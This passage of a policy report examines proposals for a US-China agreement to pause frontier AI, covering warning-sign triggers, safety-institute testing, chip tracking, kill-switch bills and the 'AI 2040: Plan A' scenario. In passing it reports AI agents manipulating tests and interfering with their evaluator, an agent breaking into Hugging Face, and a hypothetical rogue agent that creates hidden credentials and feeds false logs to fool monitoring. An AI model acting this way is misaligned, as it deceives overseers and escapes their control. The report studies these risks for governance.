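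The halt would also begin just when both countries had the best reasons to keep it, because neither gains by cheating at the higher risks in the example. This holds only if both governments believe the warning.

Because signing demands little at first, a signature is also less informative about whether a government would halt. A government that never intends to halt can sign, gain goodwill, and later dispute the evidence that the trigger has been met. The 2025 version would still impose some burdens before the trigger, since audits, reporting and inspections would start immediately. A reader of the Observatory's summary of the paper objected that dominant countries resist binding themselves, as large polluters have done over carbon emissions. The conditional design weakens that objection by postponing most of the burden, though the United States and China would still have to let outsiders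 check their most valuable industry in the meantime.

### Wagman's warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, September 2026), she assumes that distrust will continue and argues that the two countries need to agree only about catastrophe. Neither benefits from AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster, however much they differ over censorship or military use.

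She would have them negotiate when to brake, and leave aside how fast AI should advance in general. They would agree on early warning signs, such as:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- ways of working that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

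If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants the chance of being caught cheating to be high enough, and the consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying.

Wagman (2026) takes her model for the costs of non-compliance from finance. In a May article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, she proposed that panels of public and private experts assess companies and states. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face rising costs. She thought that an understanding between the United States and China would need backing from a wider coalition, such as the G20. More than 120 countries have adopted the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) framework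 for cryptocurrency that she helped to shape, so this method can spread rules without lengthy treaty ratification.

It's less clear that the method would work on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. Losing access to foreign banks is a serious threat to a small economy, but these two are much harder to isolate. The United States also already denies China many of its best chips, so it has less left to withhold.

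The Observatory's trigger is a judgment about one model's overall risk, while Wagman's is a list of signs to watch for across the whole industry. Her list could reveal danger earlier, and inspectors could monitor some of the signs, such as compute use, without access to a model. She also allows for a partial response, which governments may find easier to accept than a full stop. But "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" still need measurable thresholds. Wagman mentions an incident in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. That looks like the second sign on her list, and the two governments would have needed a rule for deciding whether one such case was enough to trigger a response.

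### Who measures the danger

The Observatory chose the safety institutes because they know how to test models and are independent of most developers. It admits that the question of how close is too close will remain hard, but replies that "someone will need to answer it". This is reasonable when the alternative is to let the companies answer it themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains that the American accord leaves companies free to define their own oversight.

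But the institutes are not independent of their governments. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most thorough tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. Washington would then rely on Chinese officials to report that a Chinese model was too dangerous, and Beijing would rely on American officials in the same way. MIRI's draft avoids this by sending inspectors from both countries to each data center. China had no official institute when the 2025 paper came out, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. China has since set one up, according to *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, published by Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

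An honest institute would also struggle, because the tests are immature. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer biology questions probably can't help make a weapon, but one that answers them well may still be of little use to an amateur.

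The 2025 outline doesn't make clear who bears the burden of proof. Under it, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but development stops if they determine that it does. It doesn't clearly specify what happens when an institute can show neither, which would be common with present tests. The pause might begin as soon as the treaty takes effect if developers must prove safety, but it might never begin if institutes must prove danger.

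The figure of 0.002 percent a year shows how demanding the first reading could be. The Observatory borrowed it from nuclear safety, where engineers can study how pumps and valves fail. AI has no comparable theory, and a developer relying on operating experience alone would need about 150,000 years without a loss of control to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk was that low. Running thousands of copies at once would not help much, because they would share the same faults.

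### If Washington and Beijing read the evidence differently

The two versions of the treaty would handle a disagreement differently. In the 2024 article, every signatory halts unsafe training once AI in general comes too close to loss of control. Under the 2025 provisions, a finding against a model stops work on that model. If the American institute failed an American model and the Chinese institute passed a similar Chinese one, the United States would have to stop while China carried on, as the China objection predicts. To prevent this, a finding against one model would have to stop comparable work in both countries.

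The parties would then need a rule for whose finding counts. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute recognises a real danger 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Halt in real danger | Halt in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutes must agree | 64% | 1% |
| Either institute is enough | 96% | 19% |

Requiring both institutes to agree would miss more than a third of real dangers. Letting either one act would catch nearly all of them, but would halt work unnecessarily much more often. On the payoffs above, China would prefer to require agreement, because a false alarm freezes it in second place. The United States would prefer to let either institute act, because a joint halt suits it even when the risk is low. Chinese commentators who already regard American calls to slow down as containment would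 suspect any alarm from Washington.

The two governments may also interpret the evidence differently. Perry World House observes that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value. A safety institute would see a model that finds unknown software flaws as a warning, but a spy agency would see it as an asset. Its owner may prefer to keep the model and hide it from the other side. If Beijing thought the warning was mistaken, its incentives would be those of the lower-risk cases in the example, where racing in secret is the better choice unless the other side is likely to find out in time.

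There is some reason to expect agreement. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Shanghai AI Lab tested models for extreme risks and got results that Jack Clark of Anthropic called similar to his own company's. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, has said that AI threatens humanity more than nuclear or biological weapons do. Governments may not agree to act on a result even when their scientists agree on it, but a halt would be much harder to arrange if the scientists disagreed.

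Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to build this common understanding by publishing regular reports, as scientists did for climate change. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps amateurs make a biological weapon. If both governments agreed beforehand on the trial's design and on what result would count as a warning, neither could easily reject the result afterwards. This is the proponents' best answer, though it suits biological weapons better than loss of control, for which nobody has an equally clear experiment.

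Others would avoid a joint trigger. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* takes the two countries' 2024 statements on nuclear weapons as a model. Each promised to keep humans in control of its own weapons, without making the promise depend on the other's. That worked because each government already wanted the policy. A long halt to frontier AI would be a far greater sacrifice, and a country that feared losing its lead would want the other's promise first.

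### Whether the warning could come too late

A trigger is useful only if it goes off early enough to act on. Suppose the institutes test every three months, the two governments argue for two months, and stopping the work takes one more month. The halt could then come up to six months after the measured ability reaches the agreed warning level. That level must therefore be no more than half the dangerous level if the ability doubles every six months, and no more than an eighth if it doubles every two months.

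All this assumes steady progress and a known danger point. The Observatory itself warned in 2024 that another invention as important as the transformer might lead to human-level AI within a few months of training. It reasonably argued that rules should therefore be ready in advance, but such a jump could also take a model past the warning level between two tests. A halt at that point would stop further training, but the dangerous model would still exist and someone might steal it.

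Proponents respond by looking for evidence earlier. The 2025 outline requires tests during development, and Wagman's signs include changes in how companies do research, which might show up before any dangerous model exists. But earlier evidence is weaker, and a model at an eighth of the dangerous level may seem harmless to a government that would rather continue.

A treaty could instead require a halt after an actual incident, which governments would find harder to explain away than a test score. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a standard definition of a critical AI incident, with about 72 hours to report one. The definition could include the theft of a model, a harmful autonomous cyberattack, or a significant loss of control. The centre proposes the definition for reporting, but it could also serve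 as a trigger. For the worst incidents, however, the halt would come after the harm.

A pact could use both kinds of evidence. Early signs would trigger more inspections and a slowdown, and a confirmed incident would trigger a full halt. Wagman's wording allows this, since she would let specified work either slow or pause. A false early alarm would also be less disruptive, which might persuade Beijing to accept a more sensitive trigger. But Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw more chance of cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Shared rules for reporting incidents would fit that narrower kind of deal and give the two governments some practice in judging the same evidence before a halt depended on it.

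## Building the means to halt before deciding to use them

A warning sign that both governments accepted would be of little use if neither could stop the work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who both work at MIRI, proposed building the means to stop first and deciding later whether to use them. The off switch they describe could shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They want a long global halt but saw no political will for one in 2025, so they mainly asked that humanity "preserve the option to halt".

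A government could agree to build a switch for halting AI without sharing MIRI's fears, because building it commits nobody to using it. Much of the equipment would also help against terrorists or thieves who got hold of a powerful model. Barnett and Scher imagine a switch with several levels, from shutting down one runaway system to a decades-long ban. They expect a full halt to start with an emergency response or a short pause, which would give governments months or a few years to set up something more permanent.

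Their paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions and offers no blueprint. They concede that plans for an off switch lack a concrete goal, and they ask whether a president could halt American AI development tomorrow. Two months later, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the technical parts in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. A "high" rating means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means the part needs significant work, and "low" means nobody has even a working prototype.

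| Part | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and sellers | High |
| Inspecting data centers | High |
| Restricting what chips do, with controls at the data center | High |
| Gathering chips into declared data centers | Medium |
| Protecting models from theft | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Restricting what chips do, with controls inside the chip | Low |

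### Finding the chips

Sales records show where most chips first went, but smugglers have moved many of them since. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a chip can help show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 km, so the chip is within 600 km. It could be in Malaysia, where the buyer said it would be, but it can't be in China. A late reply proves much less, since a slow network could also cause the delay, and a chip that never replies could be anywhere.

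The low rating for this part is now out of date. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends using signals of this kind and following up suspicious cases with physical inspections. CSET thinks the system would be affordable and give investigators useful leads, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

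No American law requires such checks yet. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to require them within a year, and in late 2026 Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could accept periodic audits instead of signals, and that a site's operator could remove anything incriminating before the auditors came. The bill also covers only chips abroad, but a halt would require the same information about chips in the United States, where companies do most frontier development.

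### Ordering a stop and carrying it out

The AI Kill Switch Act is the nearest thing to a legal power to halt. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee at the end of November. A similar Senate bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, failed in September when fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

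Even if it passed, the House bill would be an emergency brake for commercial products and would do little to stop development. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no earlier revenue, so the newest systems could escape the law for months. The bill also excludes structured tests and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied.

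Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes his view that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". He would rather make monitoring compulsory. This is a weak objection to Barnett and Scher, who want governments to build the switch before they need it and include monitoring in it.

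In June 2026, the Commerce Department also improvised a restriction, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as Goldstein notes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The government can evidently restrict at short notice who uses a model, but the order doesn't show whether it could stop a company from training the next one.

A lawful order also has to work in practice. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines cutting the electricity as a last resort and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. In its scenario, a firm licenses a model, turns it into an agent for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data center. The agent starts breaking into hospitals and utilities. The developer can't switch it off, because it runs on someone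 else's machines. Canceling the agent's known passwords wouldn't be enough, because it has created new ones that nobody has listed. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The data center's operator could still shut it down. If the operator refused, officials would need a court order, which takes time. Even if they cut the site off from the grid, backup power might keep it running, as it did at data centers in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals specify who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to stop it. Barnett and Scher had asked for rehearsals and for more than one independent way to shut down each data center.

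A planned halt to development would be easier than an emergency shutdown of a runaway agent in two respects. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a runaway agent could be at any of many small sites, while frontier training needs a few very large ones whose owners are known and can be ordered to stop. A planned halt would also leave time for a court to act. The Brown University team's findings therefore count more against the emergency use of an off switch than against a pause in development.

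### Controls in the hardware and links between governments

Controls inside the chips would let officials stop a data center without relying on its operator. These controls barely exist, and the bill to track chips would not create them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety group, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring one. Nvidia opposes putting kill switches in its chips.

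The company has a point, because anyone who broke into a remote kill switch could use it to turn off American AI, and China would have good reason to try. Barnett and Scher list the same danger among their open questions, along with the risk that a government could use the switch to seize power or that an AI system could use it against its rivals. Some proposals would deliberately give a rival country the means to shut down one's own data centers. For now, the practical controls are outside the chip, such as switching off machines at the site or limiting the connections between them.

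The last part is contact with other governments. Barnett and Scher want back-channels through which officials could calm a dispute over a suspected violation, and joint emergency exercises. They leave most of the detail to people inside government, who know which channels already exist. The parallel American and Chinese promises on nuclear weapons are a start, but neither government has agreed to show the other that it has stopped an AI project.

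### Anthropic asks for the option to pause

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, took up a similar idea in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of its research institute. They warn that AI may soon be able to design and build its own successors. By May, Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software. Favaro and Clark still considered people better at choosing which problems to work on, though that advantage was shrinking.

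An Anthropic essay concludes that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under the essay's conditions, several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had. Someone would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. One company could pause at once, but in Anthropic's view that would mostly change who was ahead.

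Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with the warning but thinks the company understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology. He argues that no pause could hold without control over the chip supply chain, and his main complaint is that the essay never mentions China. He thinks Beijing is determined to close the gap in computing power and has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage.

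This criticism is partly unfair. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, that cheating would be very tempting, and that verification of nuclear missiles took decades to develop. These are effectively claims about China, though they don't name it. But Favaro and Clark give no reason for Beijing to take part, and Goldstein is right that a plan for a pause needs one, although an option to pause needs less, at least at first.

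Other critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. The company had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said there was no chance of a slowdown even within the United States, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, said that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business. Chinese commentary also noted the timing, including Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

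A company that promises to pause once others verifiably do so doesn't have to act while nobody can verify a pause, so the promise is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic promised to do research and take action to help build the verification systems, and outsiders can test its sincerity by checking how much it spends on them. The case for building an off switch doesn't depend on the result, since a company with selfish motives can still be right that the world lacks one.

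### Why preparation seems to escape the China objection

The China objection is about what happens when the United States stops developing AI. Building an off switch doesn't stop development, so American companies would keep their lead as long as nobody used it. If danger never appeared, the country would have lost only the cost of the preparations, and if it did, both governments could act in weeks when they might otherwise have needed years.

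The example at the start of this report gives a rough idea of what such an option is worth. At the higher risks, each country loses 15 points in a race and nothing in a joint halt. Suppose an American official sees a one-in-ten chance that those risks are real, and a one-in-three chance that both governments would then agree to stop. If a halt would come too late without the preparations, they are worth 0.1 × 1/3 × 15 = 0.5 points on average. The example values a lead at 8 points, so the official should accept preparations that sacrifice up to a sixteenth of that value.

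Some of the measures needed for a halt would also help protect the American lead, such as better security against theft and tracking where chips go to keep them out of China. Others would put the lead at risk even before anyone used them. A kill switch in every chip would give Chinese hackers a target, and letting Chinese officials into American data centers could expose trade secrets. The argument for building the means to halt first therefore works well for some measures but poorly for those a joint halt would need most.

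The option's value also depends heavily on the one-in-three chance of agreement. If the official thinks that chance is one in thirty, the option is worth a tenth as much, and most of the spending on it looks wasteful.

### A switch that only one country holds

Barnett and Scher suggest that the smallest useful version of a halt switch might work only within the United States. It would restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, so the China objection would return in full when the switch was used, as it would with a trigger in American law alone. The objection would not sway someone who thinks the risk is high enough to halt even while China races.

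A domestic switch would still be useful. It could shut down one dangerous system while giving up very little of a national lead. The United States would also need the power to stop its own companies to keep its side of any agreement, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt an offer from a government without that power.

Barnett and Scher add a bolder possibility, in which the United States halts first and uses its lead to negotiate. They think the sacrifice would show Beijing that Washington was serious. But negotiators could hardly develop inspection methods within a lead of four to nine months, so the plan makes sense only if those methods already exist. This seems to me the best argument for preparing early, though China might use the months to catch up.

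A shared means of halting AI development would avoid the problem, but it needs the cooperation that people who raise the China objection say is missing. Governments could start by, for example, exchanging lists of large data centers or testing inspection equipment together, without promising to halt. Such an agreement is easier to sign because it leaves both sides free to race. But it still requires Beijing to reveal information about its AI industry that it now keeps secret, to prepare for a halt it may never want.

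### What the hawks will support

Much of the support for chip tracking comes from China hawks, who want a hard line on China and would mostly oppose a pause. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the Chip Security Act because it sees the United States as in "a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". Tom Cotton, a hawkish Republican, leads the Senate version. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) called the plan to put the act in the defense bill "a big win for China hawks".

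The chip bill has unusually broad support. Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, was an original cosponsor, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. The chip industry is the main opponent. Its trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

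Hawks already support parts of an off switch for their own reasons. They want to know whether a chip has reached China but don't need to know what an American company is doing with its own chips, so a system built for their purposes would monitor only one side. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, both countries would declare their chips, and China could buy more of them.

Beijing may also be less willing to accept monitoring technology that Washington first used to deny it chips. Barnett and Scher expect every party to a halt to want proof that nobody has hidden a back door in the monitoring hardware, and Chinese officials would have particular reason to suspect one. Tighter controls also give China more reason to make its own chips, which American trackers would not cover. I still think the technology is worth having, since inspectors could later adapt it for a joint agreement, and without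 the hawks Congress would probably not require any tracking.

### The race continues during the preparations

An off switch gets harder to build the longer the race goes on. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, which would mean far more hardware to find and watch. Developers also keep releasing models that anyone can download, and no switch can recall the copies. Barnett and Scher ask when too many capable models would be in circulation for an off switch to work, and nobody has an answer.

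One response, described by Barnett and colleagues, is a moratorium on making new AI chips, which only a few dozen advanced factories can produce. Rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had closed, so they would need much less trust than for a ban on training. But the moratorium would itself halt part of the industry, so it would lose the main attraction of an off switch, that nobody has to give anything up yet.

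A half-built switch could also make leaders more willing to race, because they believe they can stop whenever they like. The timetable gives them little reason for that confidence. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until the end of 2027 to require location checks, the first part of the switch. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continues, models will handle tasks eight times as long as today's by that deadline.

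## AI 2040: Plan A and its five-year pause

Governments that delay building an off switch for AI may have to build one during an emergency. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might build one and still keep developing AI. In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030.

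The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that writes year-by-year scenarios of how AI might develop. Its first scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is instead a recommendation, which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discussed in July in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group puts the chance that governments will do something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they did, but he considers every alternative he knows of worse.

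Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the American government makes only good decisions in the story. Other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The scenario therefore tests the deal against a self-interested China, but not against an American president who would rather race.

### Two pauses in eleven years

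| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal. New training stops for about six months while they set up monitoring. |
| 2030 to about 2035 | Development resumes under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. |
| About 2035 to 2040 | Development stops at the level of top human experts. |
| 2040 | Development restarts and leads to superintelligence. |

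The main rule is a ban on intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Outside the two pauses, models keep improving at roughly the pace of the past two decades.

"AI 2040: Plan A" sets the long pause at the level of top human experts, on the grounds that people could still control such AI without being sure that it shared their aims. The data centers' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behavior, and guards would search people for storage devices. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence. Vast numbers of the expert-level systems would work on alignment during the pause, which would continue past 2040 if they hadn't solved it by then.

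During the pause, AI capabilities stop growing, but companies keep making copies of the AI they have, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit it to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and a government dividend supports the rest. Kokotajlo expects people would find this "bewildering and scary", however rich it made them.

MIRI would let a halt last for decades, but the AI Futures Project doubts that any agreement would survive that long. Alexander points to New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. A long delay would also give a hidden project more time, and better chips and methods would eventually let a small laboratory train dangerous AI. Kokotajlo says he might prefer a complete shutdown if he were convinced that such deals could last for decades.

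### How the two countries would check each other

Each government would start by declaring where its chips are. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centers owned by big companies. Alexander reports the authors' estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The figures measure slightly different things, but each leaves one or two percent unaccounted for.

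Smuggling makes this step harder, because the Chinese government can't prove that it isn't hiding smuggled chips if it doesn't know where they are. Export controls don't address this problem. Kokotajlo argues that for a future deal, it matters less whether the US government can find the chips in China than whether the Chinese government can. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

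Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a licensed data center, as in MIRI's draft treaty. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, factories and buyers would have to register with their governments, and buyers would need permission to resell.

Existing data centers would get equipment that lets them serve customers but blocks large training runs. Companies would do their training in new data centers with built-in monitors. Kokotajlo points out that governments could start a halt today without new technology, by sending inspectors to touch the chips and confirm they are cold. The chips would earn no revenue during such a halt.

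He puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion, and the extra cost of each new data center at between 0.1 and 1 percent. For a $10 billion data center, that is $10 million to $100 million. Money is therefore a minor obstacle compared with time. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo thinks a crash program could have the new system working in six to 18 months. The six-month pause in the scenario is at the short end of that range and relies on governments having prepared some of the equipment beforehand.

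Once training restarted, companies would publish the logs from their training data centers as the work happened, including the design of each model and the methods used to align it. They would not publish the finished models, so a terrorist could not download one and remove its safeguards.

Each country would regulate its own companies. There would be no global regulator, but everyone could see what everyone else was doing and object to it. Other countries with large AI programs, or with an important part of the chip supply chain, would join over the first year or two.

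### A hidden project under a dam

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario in which the Chinese Communist Party hides an AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. The project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and companies use roughly half of them for research, so the declared researchers have about 200 times as much compute as the hidden ones. The project's size is consistent with the 98.5 percent estimate if China owns about a sixth of the world's chips, or 33 million, since 1.5 percent of that is about 500,000.

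According to Alexander, Plan A calculates that a project using the untraced chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That figure depends heavily on how much a shortage of compute slows research. If the work left in 2029 would take one year in an open race, a rough calculation gives the time the hidden project would need for it.

| How the speed of research depends on compute | If the open race uses 200 times the hidden compute | If one leading company, with 40 times the hidden compute, does the work |
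|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute | 200 years | 40 years |
| As the square root of compute | 14 years | 6 years |
| As the cube root of compute | 6 years | 3 years |

More than a decade is plausible if research speed falls at least as fast as the square root of compute and the right baseline is all declared research. But companies in a race duplicate much of one another's work, so the leader's research alone may be a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, a decade looks optimistic unless research speed falls faster than the square root of compute.

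Kokotajlo replies to people who think the hidden project would be quick that if it could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the big companies could do it in months without a deal, so anyone who fears hidden projects should fear the open race even more. Under the square-root rule, if the hidden project took two years, the whole declared industry would take less than two months. This is a good argument against someone who thinks compute matters a great deal, but it doesn't work against someone who thinks progress depends on a few ideas and hardly at all on compute. If that view is right, both would need about two years, and counting chips would give little protection.

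The hidden project could also copy what the declared companies publish. AI 2040: Plan A therefore proposes that most progress under the deal come from more chips, with better methods playing a smaller part, because spies can take a method home and run it on hidden chips but can't take a data center. The declared companies could also speed up if they suspected a rival was gaining on them, which they could not do under a complete halt.

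During the five-year pause, from about 2035, the declared models would stop improving, and a hidden project that had started from published methods could catch up with them and pass them. AI 2040 responds that by 2040 better lie detectors and AI auditors will have made inspectors very confident that no hidden project exists. It also says, with less confidence, that somebody would probably discover a project of that size even without such tools.

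The main obstacle to cheating therefore changes over time. In the early 2030s, a secret Chinese project would fail mainly because it had too few chips, and Americans could estimate that shortage in advance. In the late 2030s, the United States would rely on someone finding the project, partly with tools that nobody has built yet. Gan uses an economic model to test whether a five-year pause would hold under those conditions.

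### New data centers that a rival can destroy

Companies would keep building data centers under Plan A, so if the deal broke down, the race that followed could be faster. Kokotajlo says such a race might start with ten or even a hundred times the compute of 2029. Work that would have taken a year could then take a month. A government that meant to break the deal would do better to wait a few years.

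To remove that gain, each country would be able to destroy the data centers that the other had built since the deal. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. One method is a kill switch that the rival controls. American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If either government stopped sending its codes, the other's new chips would shut down.

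"AI 2040: Plan A" also suggests building the data centers abroad, because politicians might not trust a technical device that someone could hack. The United States might build in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China might build in Canada. In a crisis the staff would probably wreck their own chips before the other side's troops arrived. Either way, the chips would be gone with little bloodshed. Destroying data centers in Northern Virginia would mean firing missiles at the suburbs of Washington, which could start a world war.

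*5 plan a scenarios* doubts that gathering compute in other countries is realistic. Kokotajlo thinks at least a few governments would agree to host it in return for money, part ownership or a say in how AI develops. But he admits that the host would also have some power over the chips, and that arguments about who may destroy what could make the negotiations fail.

If the mechanism worked, a country that broke the deal would be back to roughly the number of chips it had in 2029, but its researchers would still have the methods they had learned and the models they had trained. Kokotajlo himself says that "you can't really uninvent algorithms". If better methods doubled what a chip could do each year, the chips of 2029 could do 64 times as much in 2035. "AI 2040: Plan A" argues that safety research would also have advanced, so the race would be no more dangerous than one without a deal.

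A harder problem is that a country might not carry out the threat. Tom Davidson, who reviewed the plan, points out that a country that destroys its rival's compute can expect to lose its own, whereas a country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating. China might gamble that the United States would tolerate a violation rather than wreck its own economy.

This danger grows as the plan succeeds. Suppose a government fears losing everything to a rival's superintelligence. If its new data centers produce 10 percent of the country's income, it should be willing to lose them once it puts the chance of that disaster above 10 percent. If they produce 80 percent, the threshold rises to 80 percent. By the late 2030s, with most people living on the proceeds of AI, very few warnings would be convincing enough to meet it.

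Kokotajlo wants destroying data centers to be costly, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He also accepts that a country might bet that the others won't go through with it. In his example, a new American president lets companies build superintelligence after real progress on alignment. Other governments are worried, but not enough to ruin their own economies by responding. He argues that this would still be an improvement on today, because years of slower and more open research would have come first. Even if he is right, Plan A only partly answers the claim that the United States would respond to cheating too late, because the United States could respond quickly but might be too unsure of the danger to do so.

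*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but judging whether a training run had become dangerous would take experts, who often disagree. It also warns that a country less dependent on AI might destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage. An American leader would have reason to worry about this, since China is strong in manufacturing.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centers and let the software improve. If that deal broke down, a country would have to spend a long time building before it could race at full speed. Another contributor to Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, prefers a similar version and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo calls the idea very reasonable but prefers his own for two main reasons. He thinks new methods are more likely than bigger data centers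 to break the techniques that keep AI safe, and he wants spare compute in case the safest kind of AI needs ten times as much. Davidson's version would give a hidden project better software, while Kokotajlo's would make a broken deal more dangerous because there would be more chips.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

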